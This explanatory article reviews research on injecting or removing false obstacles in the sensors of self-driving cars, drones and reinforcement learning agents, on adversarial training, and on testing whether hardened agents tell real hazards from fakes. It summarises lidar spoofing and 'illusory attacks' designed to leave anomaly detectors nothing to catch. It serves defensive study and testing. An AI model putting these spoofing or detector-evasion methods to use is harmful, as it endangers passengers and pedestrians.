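# Can agents hardened against false obstacles tell real hazards from spoofed ones, and does the hardening hold against unseen attacks?

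## What are injected false obstacles, and how are agents hardened against them?

An injected false obstacle is a nonexistent object that an attacker makes appear in the inputs of a robot, drone, car or software agent. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, simulated an early example with Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The car was moving at 43 km/h when the attack added a few dozen false points to the data from its lidar, a scanner that measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Apollo classified the points as a vehicle just ahead and stopped the car within a second. On a road, braking that hard could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. In another simulation, a false vehicle in front of a car waiting at a red light kept it from moving after the light turned green.

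Developers can harden an agent against such attacks by training it on them until it completes its task despite them. This is usually called adversarial training, and much of the research on it concerns reinforcement learning agents.

### Policies, observations and threat models

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. It learns a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. They add that in many practical tasks the agent has no direct access to the full state. Instead it has an observation, which is whatever its sensors or inputs report. The true state is the actual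 situation, such as where the walls are and whether the lane is empty. Ordinary sensor noise already makes the observation differ from the true state. An attacker who injects a false obstacle deliberately increases that difference without changing the true state.

Some vehicles run on a chain of programs instead of a single learned policy. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers on sensor spoofing, describes this chain as the standard design. Perception software estimates the vehicle's own motion and its surroundings, planning software chooses a course, and control software moves the wheels or rotors. A false obstacle enters as an error in perception, and the later stages use it as if it were correct. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes the same problem in robots in general, where perception errors spread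 and grow as they pass into plans and actions.

This difference in design affects how easily people can tell what an agent has learned. Apollo keeps a list of perceived obstacles, so an engineer can check whether the fake is on it. A policy that maps observations directly to actions may not have such a list, so an observer must judge mainly from its behaviour.

A security claim depends on a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can alter. Cao and colleagues give their attacker "white-box" access, or full knowledge of the neural network under attack. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors, and cannot touch the vehicle or its software. Other researchers let the attacker rewrite every observation the agent receives, within some limit. An agent that withstands one of these attackers may fail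 against another.

### Three kinds of false obstacle

The least visible attacks make small changes to the numbers an agent receives. The attacker can change every input value, such as the brightness of each pixel, by up to a fixed amount called the attack budget, written ε (epsilon). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacked agents that play Atari video games with ε set to 1/255 of the brightness range, a change too small for a human player to notice. An agent that had won Pong by the maximum 21 points lost by 21 points under attack. A person would see no added object in such an image, so any false obstacle exists only in the neural network's response to it.

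An attacker with access to the data can instead write a whole object into it. Cars that pool their sensor readings are one target, because each car has to trust what the others send. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who controls one such car and sends the others either fabricated lidar data or fabricated intermediate results from an object detector. In simulation, every version of the attack succeeded more than 86% of the time. In experiments with three real vehicles running Apollo, the attacks triggered hard braking and collisions. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents a subtler attack that keeps the number of objects the same. It shifts the reported position of a real vehicle towards the victim's lane, a little in each frame, and so evades defences that look for objects appearing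 or vanishing.

Physical attacks deceive the sensor instead of altering its data directly. Xu and colleagues list lasers against lidar, radio waves against radar, sound against ultrasonic sensors and projected light against cameras. Ordinary mirrors can also work. In experiments described in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), reflections produced a phantom vehicle in a car's lidar data, and the planning software ordered an emergency stop. Attack equipment has improved quickly. In *ATLAS*, a benchmark of lidar attacks, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) report that an early demonstration injected 140 points, while later lasers injected 4,200 and electromagnetic interference injected 16,000.

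Cao and colleagues' experiment belongs to the weak end of that range. They first replayed the laser traces of earlier spoofing work into road data that Baidu had recorded in Sunnyvale, California, then tried 100 viewing angles and 100 random arrangements of points. None of these attempts made Apollo's perception software output a fake obstacle. One likely reason is that their laser covered only 8 degrees of the horizontal view, whereas a real car nearby fills a much wider angle and can return as many as a thousand points. They then used an optimisation procedure to fit arrangements of points to Apollo's neural network. With 60 points, the most the equipment could place reliably, these arrangements produced an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead about 75% of the time. Apollo classified every successful fake as a vehicle, although the procedure did not aim for one.

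These figures describe 2019 software under conditions that favoured the attacker. The team used a computer to combine indoor laser measurements with road recordings, and did not fire the laser at a moving car. The simulator also had no physics engine, so the one-second stop is evidence of what the software planned, not of how a real car would have braked. Later attacks could be simpler because attackers had up to 4,200 points, enough to replay the recorded shape of a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues report in *ATLAS* that this fooled two widely used detectors between 51% and 98% of the time.

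*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compares several attacks on small research vehicles that follow a track by camera. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. In the "phantom" attack, a projector threw false lane lines onto the floor. The mean steering deviation was 0.27, against 0.42 for PGD, a strong pixel-level attack. PGD ran on the vehicle's own processor, raising the processing time per frame by 3,360% and cutting the frame rate by more than two thirds. The phantom attack left both close to normal.

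Nguyen and colleagues write that phantoms "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". The network in their experiment was meant to follow lane lines, and it followed false ones. The experiment was modest. The vehicles moved at 1 to 2 metres per second, had a single camera and no defences, and were tested with false lane lines, whereas an attacker on a road might project a pedestrian. But the distinction between intended functionality and vulnerabilities also applies to obstacles. A network's sensitivity to tiny changes in pixels is a defect that a developer can hope to fix. Braking for something that looks exactly like a car is intended behaviour, and without further information, a network can't be changed to ignore the fake without also ignoring real cars.

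### Removal attacks

A removal attack is the opposite of injection. It makes a real hazard vanish from the observation or look farther away than it is. *You Can't See Me* (2022) demonstrates one against lidar. False echoes that appear to come from very close range replace the genuine ones, and the sensor discards them as too near, so the obstacle disappears from the data. Later lasers can erase a vehicle at a distance by blanking a 20-degree slice of the view. When cars share data, a car that sends false data can delete an object as easily as add one, or make an approaching car appear to be out of the victim's path.

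Defending against injection conflicts with defending against removal. An injected obstacle causes a false stop, which is any braking, halting or swerving for something that is not there. A successful removal causes a missed hazard. Requiring more evidence before a car brakes reduces false stops but makes real obstacles easier to hide, while requiring less does the reverse.

The nine lidar detectors in *ATLAS* fit this pattern. Detectors that ranked well against removal tended to rank badly against injection (R² = 0.87). The detectors with the best scores on ordinary driving data were among the more vulnerable to injected vehicles. Zhang and colleagues blame object database sampling, a common training practice that pastes stored objects into new scenes to give the detector more examples. The result shows that resistance to one kind of attack is poor evidence of resistance to the other, but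 it isn't evidence about hardening, because none of these detectors had been trained against attacks.

### Adversarial training as a game

Adversarial training took its standard form in image classification. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as a min-max problem, with one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

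Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the adjustable parameters of the network. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. Δ is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner step finds the change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer step adjusts θ to make the loss under that change as small as possible. Training repeats the two steps many times.

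A classifier gives one answer and is finished. An agent's action changes what happens next, and a single wrong turn may spoil everything after it. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2020 paper with the Pong result, therefore extended the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. That model consists of states, actions, rewards R, the probabilities p of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Their version, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, adds an attacker ν and a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may present when the true state is s. At each step:

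1. The world is in state s, and the attacker shows the agent ν(s), some member of B(s).
2. The agent chooses an action from π(a | ν(s)).
3. The world moves on from s, because the attacker has changed only the observation.

In their experiments B(s) contains every ŝ in which no single input value differs from s by more than ε. The value of a fixed policy against the worst possible attacker, Ṽ, then satisfies

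Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The false observation ŝ enters this formula only through the policy, while rewards and state transitions depend on the true state s. An injected obstacle fits this formula if s is an empty lane and ŝ is the same lane with a car in it, provided B(s) is large enough to include the observation with the whole car added. A small ε will usually exclude it.

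Zhang and colleagues found that attacking an agent during otherwise ordinary training mostly failed to harden it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an ordinary agent earned a reward of about 3,168 without attack and 733 under the strongest attack. An agent attacked during half its training steps earned 174 and 42. The researchers' own method adds a penalty whenever the policy acts differently on the true state s and on some perturbed state ŝ in B(s). On Hopper, one version earned about 3,704 without attack and 1,224 under the strongest attack. On Humanoid, a harder walking task, another version earned 6,074 under attack, while the ordinary agent's reward fell from 5,271 to 884.

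The penalty is based on a theorem that limits how much an attacker can reduce a policy's expected return in any state. The limit is a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities on s and on ŝ, so an attacker can do no harm if that difference is zero. The penalty therefore trains the policy to act the same way on s and ŝ, and it contains no term for whether the car in the observation is real.

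### A second agent that learns to attack

In a variant of adversarial training the attacker is itself a learning agent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, a method usually shortened to RARL, train a protagonist with policy μ and an adversary with policy ν in a zero-sum game, so that whatever one gains the other loses:

max over μ of min over ν of E [ Σₜ r(sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ) ]

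The reward r at each step t depends on the state and on the actions of both players, a¹ for the protagonist and a² for the adversary. The protagonist trains for a number of rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary trains against the updated protagonist, and the cycle repeats. Pinto and colleagues warn that a protagonist can overfit to an adversary that never changes, and that an adversary with unlimited strength can always stop the protagonist from completing the task, which makes learning unstable.

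On simulated walking robots, the results were good but uneven. The best RARL policy beat the best ordinary policy on two tasks (5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, for example) and was level or marginally behind on three. RARL policies also coped better with changes to the robot's mass or the ground's friction, which was the method's main purpose. The method has a reputation for being hard to train. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work that found instability and trouble converging even in simple linear problems.

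RARL's original adversary pushed on the robot's foot or torso, and the robot was right to react because the push was real. Hardening against false obstacles needs an adversary that changes the agent's observations instead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides such an adversary. Once the agent's policy is fixed, attacking it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Standard algorithms can therefore train the attacker, and the agent and attacker can take turns training, as in RARL.

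Their simplest demonstration is a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the attacker may misreport the agent's position by one square. This repeatedly drives an agent into a trap even if its policy is perfect for the grid without an attacker, and even though that policy is a plain table rather than a neural network. A policy that uses past observations and actions can still reach the goal. Memory helps because a single false reading may look exactly like a real one, while a series of them has to agree with the moves the agent has made. In their larger experiments, agents with memory also tended to be more robust.

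### What success under attack leaves open

An appendix to the 2020 paper gives a small example that is relevant to false obstacles. A world has three states and two actions, and the attacker can present any state as any other. Without the attacker, the best policy has a value of 100 in every state. Under attack its value falls to 0, because the attacker can always induce the wrong action. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state has a value of 50, with or without the attacker. Zhang and colleagues write that the adversary "has no power" over this policy because it is the same for all states. Measured by reward lost to the attack, the random policy is perfectly robust, but only because it ignores its observations.

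Suppose two cars have been through adversarial training and neither now stops for injected vehicles. One has learned to discriminate, meaning it has picked up some difference between false vehicles and real ones and still brakes for the real ones. The other responds less to vehicles of any kind, so it avoids false stops but misses real hazards. On a road where every vehicle is injected, both cars complete every trip, and their success rates under attack are identical. They behave differently only when a real vehicle is in the lane.

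## When is it possible at all to tell a real hazard from a fabricated one?

A car can learn to tell real vehicles from false ones only if they differ in something it observes. Even when they do, the evidence is rarely conclusive, and the car must still choose between braking and driving on. It has to estimate how likely the obstacle is to be real and weigh how bad each possible mistake would be, and a car that does both correctly may still brake for a fake.

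### From evidence to a decision

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. In the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds. For an apparent obstacle and a piece of evidence e about it:

P(real | e) / P(fake | e) = [ P(real) / P(fake) ] × [ P(e | real) / P(e | fake) ]

The prior odds reflect how often apparent obstacles in that setting turn out to be real. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence e if the obstacle is real with its probability if the obstacle is fake. Suppose nine in ten apparent obstacles are real, so the prior odds are 9 to 1, and the evidence is 50 times as probable if the obstacle is fake. The posterior odds are then 9 to 50, so P(real) is 9/59, or about 15%.

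The decision needs costs as well. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an analysis of classifiers whose errors have unequal costs, recommends the choice with the lowest expected cost. For the car, that means stopping when

P(real | e) × cost of a missed hazard > P(fake | e) × cost of a false stop

Loss here means how much worse a mistake is than the correct action. If the loss from a missed hazard is 1,000 times that from a false stop, driving on has an expected loss of about 153 false stops, and stopping has an expected loss of less than one. The car should therefore stop, even though the obstacle is probably fake. It should drive on only when the evidence for a fake exceeds the prior odds that the obstacle is real times the loss ratio, which is 9 × 1,000, or 9,000 to 1. With a loss ratio of 10, the threshold falls to 90 to 1, and evidence of 50 to 1 is still too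 weak.

The same logic applies outside driving. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the rule to explain why bodies produce so many needless alarms, such as panic attacks. If fleeing from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, fleeing is still optimal even though 99 flights in 100 are false alarms.

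A false stop alone therefore does not prove a failure to discriminate. Suppose two cars both estimate a 15% chance that an obstacle is real. One has a cost ratio of 1,000 and brakes. The other has a cost ratio of 5, which sets its bar for braking at 45 to 1, and drives on. An observer who saw only this encounter might credit the second car with better recognition, but the cars differ only in the relative weight they give each kind of mistake. Separating recognition from caution requires trials with both real and fake obstacles, scored for hits and false alarms.

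The prior odds that an obstacle is real vary from place to place, so a probability that was correct in training can be wrong on the road. Suppose half the obstacles in a car's training were fake, and the car sees evidence that is 50 times as likely to come from a fake obstacle as from a real one. In training, the correct P(real) would be 2%. On a road where only one apparent obstacle in 10,000 is fake, the same evidence makes it 99.5%. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct one at another. The formula requires an explicit probability, which a policy that outputs only actions may not provide. It also assumes that real and fake obstacles each look the same in both places, but an attacker can change what the fakes look like.

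An attacker can also change the base rate by flooding a road with fakes. If 99 in 100 apparent obstacles there are fake, then even if hitting a real obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for a fake one, evidence favoring a fake by about 10 to 1 is enough to justify driving on. The attacker can thus make even a car that weighs the risks correctly more willing to drive at things that might be real.

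### Attacks that leave nothing to detect

These calculations assume that the evidence favours one side. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who try to leave no such evidence. Most attackers who falsify observations choose each false reading for the damage it does, ignoring whether the sequence makes sense. An agent that has learned how its environment normally changes can exploit this by predicting each observation from the previous one and its own action, and raising an alarm if the prediction is badly wrong.

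To define an attack that avoids this, Franzmeyer and colleagues compare two probability distributions over whole sequences of observations and actions. Call the distribution in normal operation ρ, and the one that the agent experiences under attacker ν ρ_ν. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, and equals zero only if they are identical:

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = E [ log ρ(τ) − log ρ_ν(τ) ]

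Here τ is a sequence and E is the average over normal operation. An illusory attack lowers the agent's expected reward as much as possible while keeping this divergence below a chosen limit. A perfect illusory attack changes what the agent observes but keeps the divergence at exactly zero, so every sequence is as probable with the attack as without it. The likelihood ratio between "attack" and "no attack" is therefore 1. The agent's posterior odds equal its prior odds however long it watches, and no statistical test on its observations can beat guessing.

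Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a one-step problem that has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. A comparable road example is a gate that is closed on a third of all trips. An ordinary attacker always shows the car the opposite of the truth. In the original problem, this cuts the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, but in the road example it also means the car sees a closed gate on two thirds of its trips instead of one third. Each closed gate the car sees doubles the odds that an attack is under way, and each open gate halves them. During an attack, the odds double on average once every three trips, so they rise from even to 1,000 to 1 after about 30.

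The perfect attacker shows an open gate whenever the gate is closed, and a closed gate on half of the trips when it is open. The car still sees a closed gate on a third of its trips. Avoiding detection this way makes the attack less damaging, since the car's average reward is now 1/6 instead of 0. To keep the count of closed gates unchanged, the attacker has to hide one real closed gate for every false one it adds. This constraint applies only to repeated attacks, because the car can't detect a single plausible false obstacle by counting closed gates.

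Longer tasks need a different attack technique, because the false observations must also respond correctly to what the agent does. In CartPole, one of the tasks in the experiments, a moving cart has to balance a pole. The attacker mirrors the first observation, so that a pole leaning left appears to lean right. It then ignores the real pole and sends the agent observations from a simulation that reacts to the agent's actions as a real pole would. Left and right leans are equally common at the start, so nothing in the sequence looks unusual to the agent, which balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

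Franzmeyer and colleagues tested such attacks on four simulated control tasks. Their detector used the prediction method described above, with its threshold set to flag about 3% of normal runs. The results for Hopper, the one-legged robot, show the trade-off between damage and detection:

| Attack on Hopper | Attack budget | Runs flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% | 958 |
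| Ordinary learned attack | 0.2 | 95.6% | −762 |
| Learned illusory attack | 0.2 | 1.6% | −261 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 1 | 3.1% | 679 |

The perfect attack did modest damage to Hopper, but on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it cut the average reward from 2,595 to about 6. The detector flagged 2.9% of those runs and 3.1% of runs with no attack.

The low figure for the learned attack is weaker evidence than the one for the perfect attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the learned attack's divergence limit to this detector's sensitivity on each task, so a better detector might catch it. No detector that uses only the agent's observations could catch a perfect attack.

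People did no better than the software. Ten graduate students watched an introductory video of each of two tasks, then short clips of normal and attacked runs, and marked the clips in which the system seemed different. They marked 81% of clips with the ordinary learned attack, 32% of clips with an illusory attack, and 34% of normal clips. The study is small and the clips were short, only 10 frames for CartPole, so people with more time or experience might do better. Still, the students noticed most of the ordinary attacks in clips of the same length.

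Franzmeyer and colleagues found that hardening helped little once the attacker could make large changes. They tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to observations so that small changes matter less, and adversarial training against a learned attacker. With an attack budget of 0.05, smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% on average and adversarial training by 10%. With a budget of 0.2, the improvements were 15% and 8%.

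The researchers therefore recommend a two-stage defence in which the agent switches to a contingency plan when a detector finds an anomaly. They call for better detectors and for policies that incorporate them. Because a sufficiently careful attacker can evade any detector of this kind, they also want developers to secure the observation channels through hardware and system design. They acknowledge that some agents, such as a drone that cannot simply stop above a crowd, have no safe contingency plan.

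A perfect illusory attack requires control of everything the agent observes, an accurate model of the world and knowledge of each action the agent takes. Someone with a laser at the roadside has none of these in full, but there are easier approximations. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that learn to predict their own camera images, includes one among its comparison methods. This version penalises the attacker when an altered image strays too far from a prediction of the unaltered one, so it needs a reasonable predictor rather than a perfect simulation.

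### Information that could break the tie

Training alone cannot make a policy brake for a real obstacle and ignore a false one if both produce exactly the same history of observations. To tell them apart, the agent needs information that the attacker has failed to control or imitate.

Watching for longer is one way to get stronger evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so ten observations that each favour a fake by only 2 to 1 combine to about 1,000 to 1. But if one laser produces the same phantom in ten consecutive lidar scans, the scans aren't independent, and the last nine may add almost nothing to the first.

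A car in traffic also has little time to check whether an obstacle is real. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, the car travelled at 43 km/h, or 12 metres per second, and the false obstacles appeared 2 to 8 metres ahead. A real obstacle at that distance would leave no time for a second check. Slowing down is a useful compromise, since it is less disruptive than a full stop and gives the car more time to check.

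A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the danger of delaying a response to a possible hazard. According to the official US accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian on March 18, 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes "action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers had added to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It held back any planned braking for one second while it alerted the human safety driver. The car could still have softened the impact by braking during that second. The driver began braking only after the collision. No attacker was involved, but a developer who adds a similar delay to defend against injected obstacles also risks braking too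 late for a real one.

An agent can also probe the world by acting and checking whether it responds as expected. Engineers who protect industrial control systems sometimes add a small secret variation, called a watermark, to the commands they send. If an attacker replays old sensor recordings, the recordings contain no response to the watermark. Probing fails against the CartPole attacker described above, whose simulation reacts correctly to every action. Probing works only if the attacker does not know what the agent did, or does not know the world well enough to fake the result.

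*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) calculates how much better the agent's knowledge has to be. The attacker in the paper first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then feeds the agent false readings generated from what it has learned. The agent has learned only how much reward to expect after each action in each state. Its detector compares that expectation with the reward received plus the discounted value of the state that appears to follow. It averages the discrepancies separately for each state-action pair so that random noise cancels out.

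Let q be an upper limit on the error in the agent's learned values, and γ the discount factor. Without an attack, the average discrepancy stays within (1 + γ)q. Let Φ be the smallest effect that the attacker's errors about the world have on the expected value of any action. Under attack, the average discrepancy is at least Φ − (1 + γ)q. The two ranges are certain not to overlap only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)q

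Rani and Franceschetti call this the "information advantage" condition. When it holds, the probability that their detector catches the attack and avoids false alarms approaches 1 as observations accumulate. An attacker with a perfect model has Φ = 0 and escapes detection. An attacker can also make detection harder by attacking intermittently. If it attacks a tenth of the time, Φ has to be ten times as large for the guarantee to hold.

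The time the agent needs to learn grows in proportion to the time the attacker spends watching. Simulations of a random walk over 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times, agreed with this prediction. The result has not been extended to camera images or other large, continuous inputs, and it guarantees detection only in the long run. That may be enough for a factory that an attacker is slowly pushing towards failure, but it is little help to a car that has to decide within a second.

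A sensor the attacker can't alter avoids this race. Real robots often have several sensors, and an attacker may be able to alter only some of them. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of poisoned training data, assumes the attacker can alter a robot's camera images but not its lidar readings. Comparing the two can then expose an object that appears in only one.

Another observer can serve the same purpose. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers teams of agents in which the attacker can corrupt the observations of only a limited number of members, leaving the rest with accurate ones. But a second observer helps only if the agent has good reason to trust it. In the experiments on cars that share sensor data, the other observer supplied the false obstacles.

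An agent with a trustworthy sensor also has to learn to rely on it. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in CartPole by letting the attacker falsify only part of the observation. When the pole readings were true and the cart readings false, an agent with ordinary training kept the pole up for about 10 time steps, while one trained against an illusory attacker managed 182. When the cart readings were true and the pole readings false, the same kind of training raised the result only from about 9 steps to 16. Training taught the agent to use the true readings, but it could not infer enough about the pole's lean from those of the cart.

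## How can one test whether an agent tells them apart?

Researchers usually report how often a hardened agent completes its task with and without an attack. An agent can score well on both measures even if it cannot tell real obstacles from false ones. Suppose a spoofing laser leaves a faint haze of stray points across the whole lidar scan. A car could learn to brake for obstacles when the scan is clear and ignore them all when it is hazy. It would pass every trial without an attack, where the obstacles are real, and every trial under attack, where they are false. But it would hit a pedestrian who stepped into the road while the laser was on. Neither score reveals this failure, because no trial puts a real obstacle in the car's path during an attack.

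Some drone studies record dangerous encounters under attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) compares a hardened policy with an ordinary one as an attacker corrupts more and more of what the drones observe. With no corruption, the two are about equally safe. Near the maximum corruption, the ordinary policy has about 18 near mid-air collisions per episode and the hardened one about 5. That is a gain in safety, but a policy could also achieve it by steering widely around everything, including aircraft that are not there, and a count of near-collisions does not include these needless manoeuvres.

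*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) states that "mission success alone is insufficient to characterize attack impact", because drones under attack can still reach their destination. It therefore also compares how close a drone seemed to come to an obstacle with how close it really came. This comparison measures how badly the attack distorts the drone's perception of its surroundings, but not whether the drone would treat a real obstacle differently from a false one.

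### Hit rate, false-stop rate and d′

Measuring discrimination takes two rates. The hit rate is the share of real hazards for which the agent stops, and the false-stop rate is the share of false obstacles for which it stops. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise, combines them into a sensitivity index called d′ ("dee-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-stop rate)

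The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28.

The formula comes from a simple model of the decision. Each obstacle gives the agent some evidence that it is real, and the agent stops if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence varies between encounters, following one bell curve for real obstacles and another for false ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′. Raising the threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-stop rate but leaves d′ unchanged. An agent with a d′ of zero stops equally often for real and false obstacles.

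Here are three imaginary agents, an original and two hardened versions of it:

| Agent | Hit rate | False-stop rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Hardened agent A | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Hardened agent B | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

Only A has become better at telling fakes from real hazards, but a test that contains only fakes would not show this, because A and B each ignore 90% of them. B has just become less likely to stop. If a developer raised the original agent's threshold until it stopped for 10% of fakes, its hit rate would fall to about 58%, almost the same as B's.

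A discriminates better than the original, but it is not necessarily safer. On a route with 100 real and 100 false obstacles, the original misses one real hazard and makes 80 false stops, while A misses ten and makes ten. Under the cost-weighted stopping rule, A does better only if a missed hazard is less than about eight times as bad as a false stop. On a road, it is usually far worse than that. A's developer could fix this by lowering the threshold until A also stopped for 99% of real hazards. Its false-stop rate would then be about 41%, roughly half the original's. The same adjustment to B would bring its false-stop rate back to about 79%.

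These calculations assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which a tester cannot confirm from a single pair of rates. The tester can check by measuring both rates at several thresholds and plotting one against the other as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This is easy for a detector with an adjustable threshold, but a policy that outputs only actions may not have one. Retraining the policy with a different penalty for false stops could shift how readily it stops, but could also change how well it tells real hazards from spoofed ones.

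Both rates also need enough trials. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) evaluates an emergency-braking monitor in simulation, with no attacker. When a vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But only 18 trials in that set needed no braking. The monitor braked in four of them, a false-stop rate of 22%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%. In a second set, with traffic crossing the vehicle's path, the monitor braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and made 799 false stops in 71,497 trials. Those figures give a fairly precise d′ of about 3.0.

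Fewer trials can be enough when the difference is large. With 100 real and 100 false obstacles for each agent, the gap of 1.0 between A and B would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 of each, the gap would be only about 1.4 times its standard error.

### Building a decisive test

A fair test has to include real and false obstacles under the same attack conditions. Four kinds of trial would do this:

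| Obstacle in the agent's path | Attack | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Off | Stop |
| Real | On, with the fake outside the path | Stop |
| False | On | Continue |
| None | On, with the fake outside the path | Continue |

The two usual scores come from the first and third rows. The car that ignores everything in a hazy scan would fail the second row, and a car that brakes at any sign of an attack would fail the fourth.

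The real and spoofed scenes should match in everything except whether the obstacle is real. Otherwise the agent might pass the test by noticing something irrelevant, such as real cars always appearing in daylight. In a simulator, a tester can match the scenes by recording the lidar points from a parked car, removing the car, and having the attacker replay the points in its place. The tester should also state what evidence could still reveal the fake, since even the best policy would have a d′ of zero against a perfect fake.

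*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) uses matched scenes to study a driving model that turns camera images into a planned path. In each of 38 scenes, another car either drives on or stops in the way. The model never hit the car when it drove on, but hit the stopped car in 42% of the scenes. The researchers excluded 14 scenes in which the stopped car did not test braking, mostly because the model's usual path already avoided it. In the other 24, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13. The study uses only real obstacles, so it measures only missed hazards. It still shows why testers must check that each hazard requires braking, and must count a crash as a miss even if the model slowed slightly first.

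The researchers could also detect the hazard in the model's internal activity well before its planned path changed. A network may therefore contain the information needed to recognise a hazard without acting on it in time. Examining this activity can help explain a failure, but the score should depend on what the vehicle does.

Some episodes should contain both real and fake obstacles. Their order should vary, because an agent that has just met three fakes may assume the next obstacle is fake too. The proportion of fakes should also vary, because if it is always nine in ten, an agent can learn to drive on without looking closely at any obstacle.

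The real hazards in the test should include shapes absent from training, such as an overturned trailer or a fallen tree. An agent trained with ordinary cars as its real obstacles may have learned to treat anything unfamiliar as fake. It would then have a high hit rate in a test with ordinary cars but drive into the trailer.

The attacks need similar variety. Developers can keep some kinds out of training and use them only in the test. *ARMOR* (2025) trained drone controllers on false GPS data and tested them on gyroscope attacks. The final trials need an adaptive attacker. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against phantoms that roadside mirrors create in lidar data, considers an attacker who knows the complete design and every parameter value. For a learned policy, the attacker should be able to train against the hardened agent and aim for either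 error, by making a fake look more real or a real hazard look fake. Attackers have a new reason to try the second when an agent has learned to ignore fakes.

### The US test for automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, a US standard for ordinary cars, already tests for both kinds of error, though without an attacker. It covers automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent. The text is in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

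In the must-brake tests, the car has to avoid touching a test vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin. The test vehicle may be stopped, moving slowly or braking. The mannequin may cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, and some of these tests take place in the dark. In one pedestrian test, a child mannequin emerges from behind two parked vehicles. The standard sets a range of speeds for many tests. For example, a car must avoid a stopped vehicle without help from the driver at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h.

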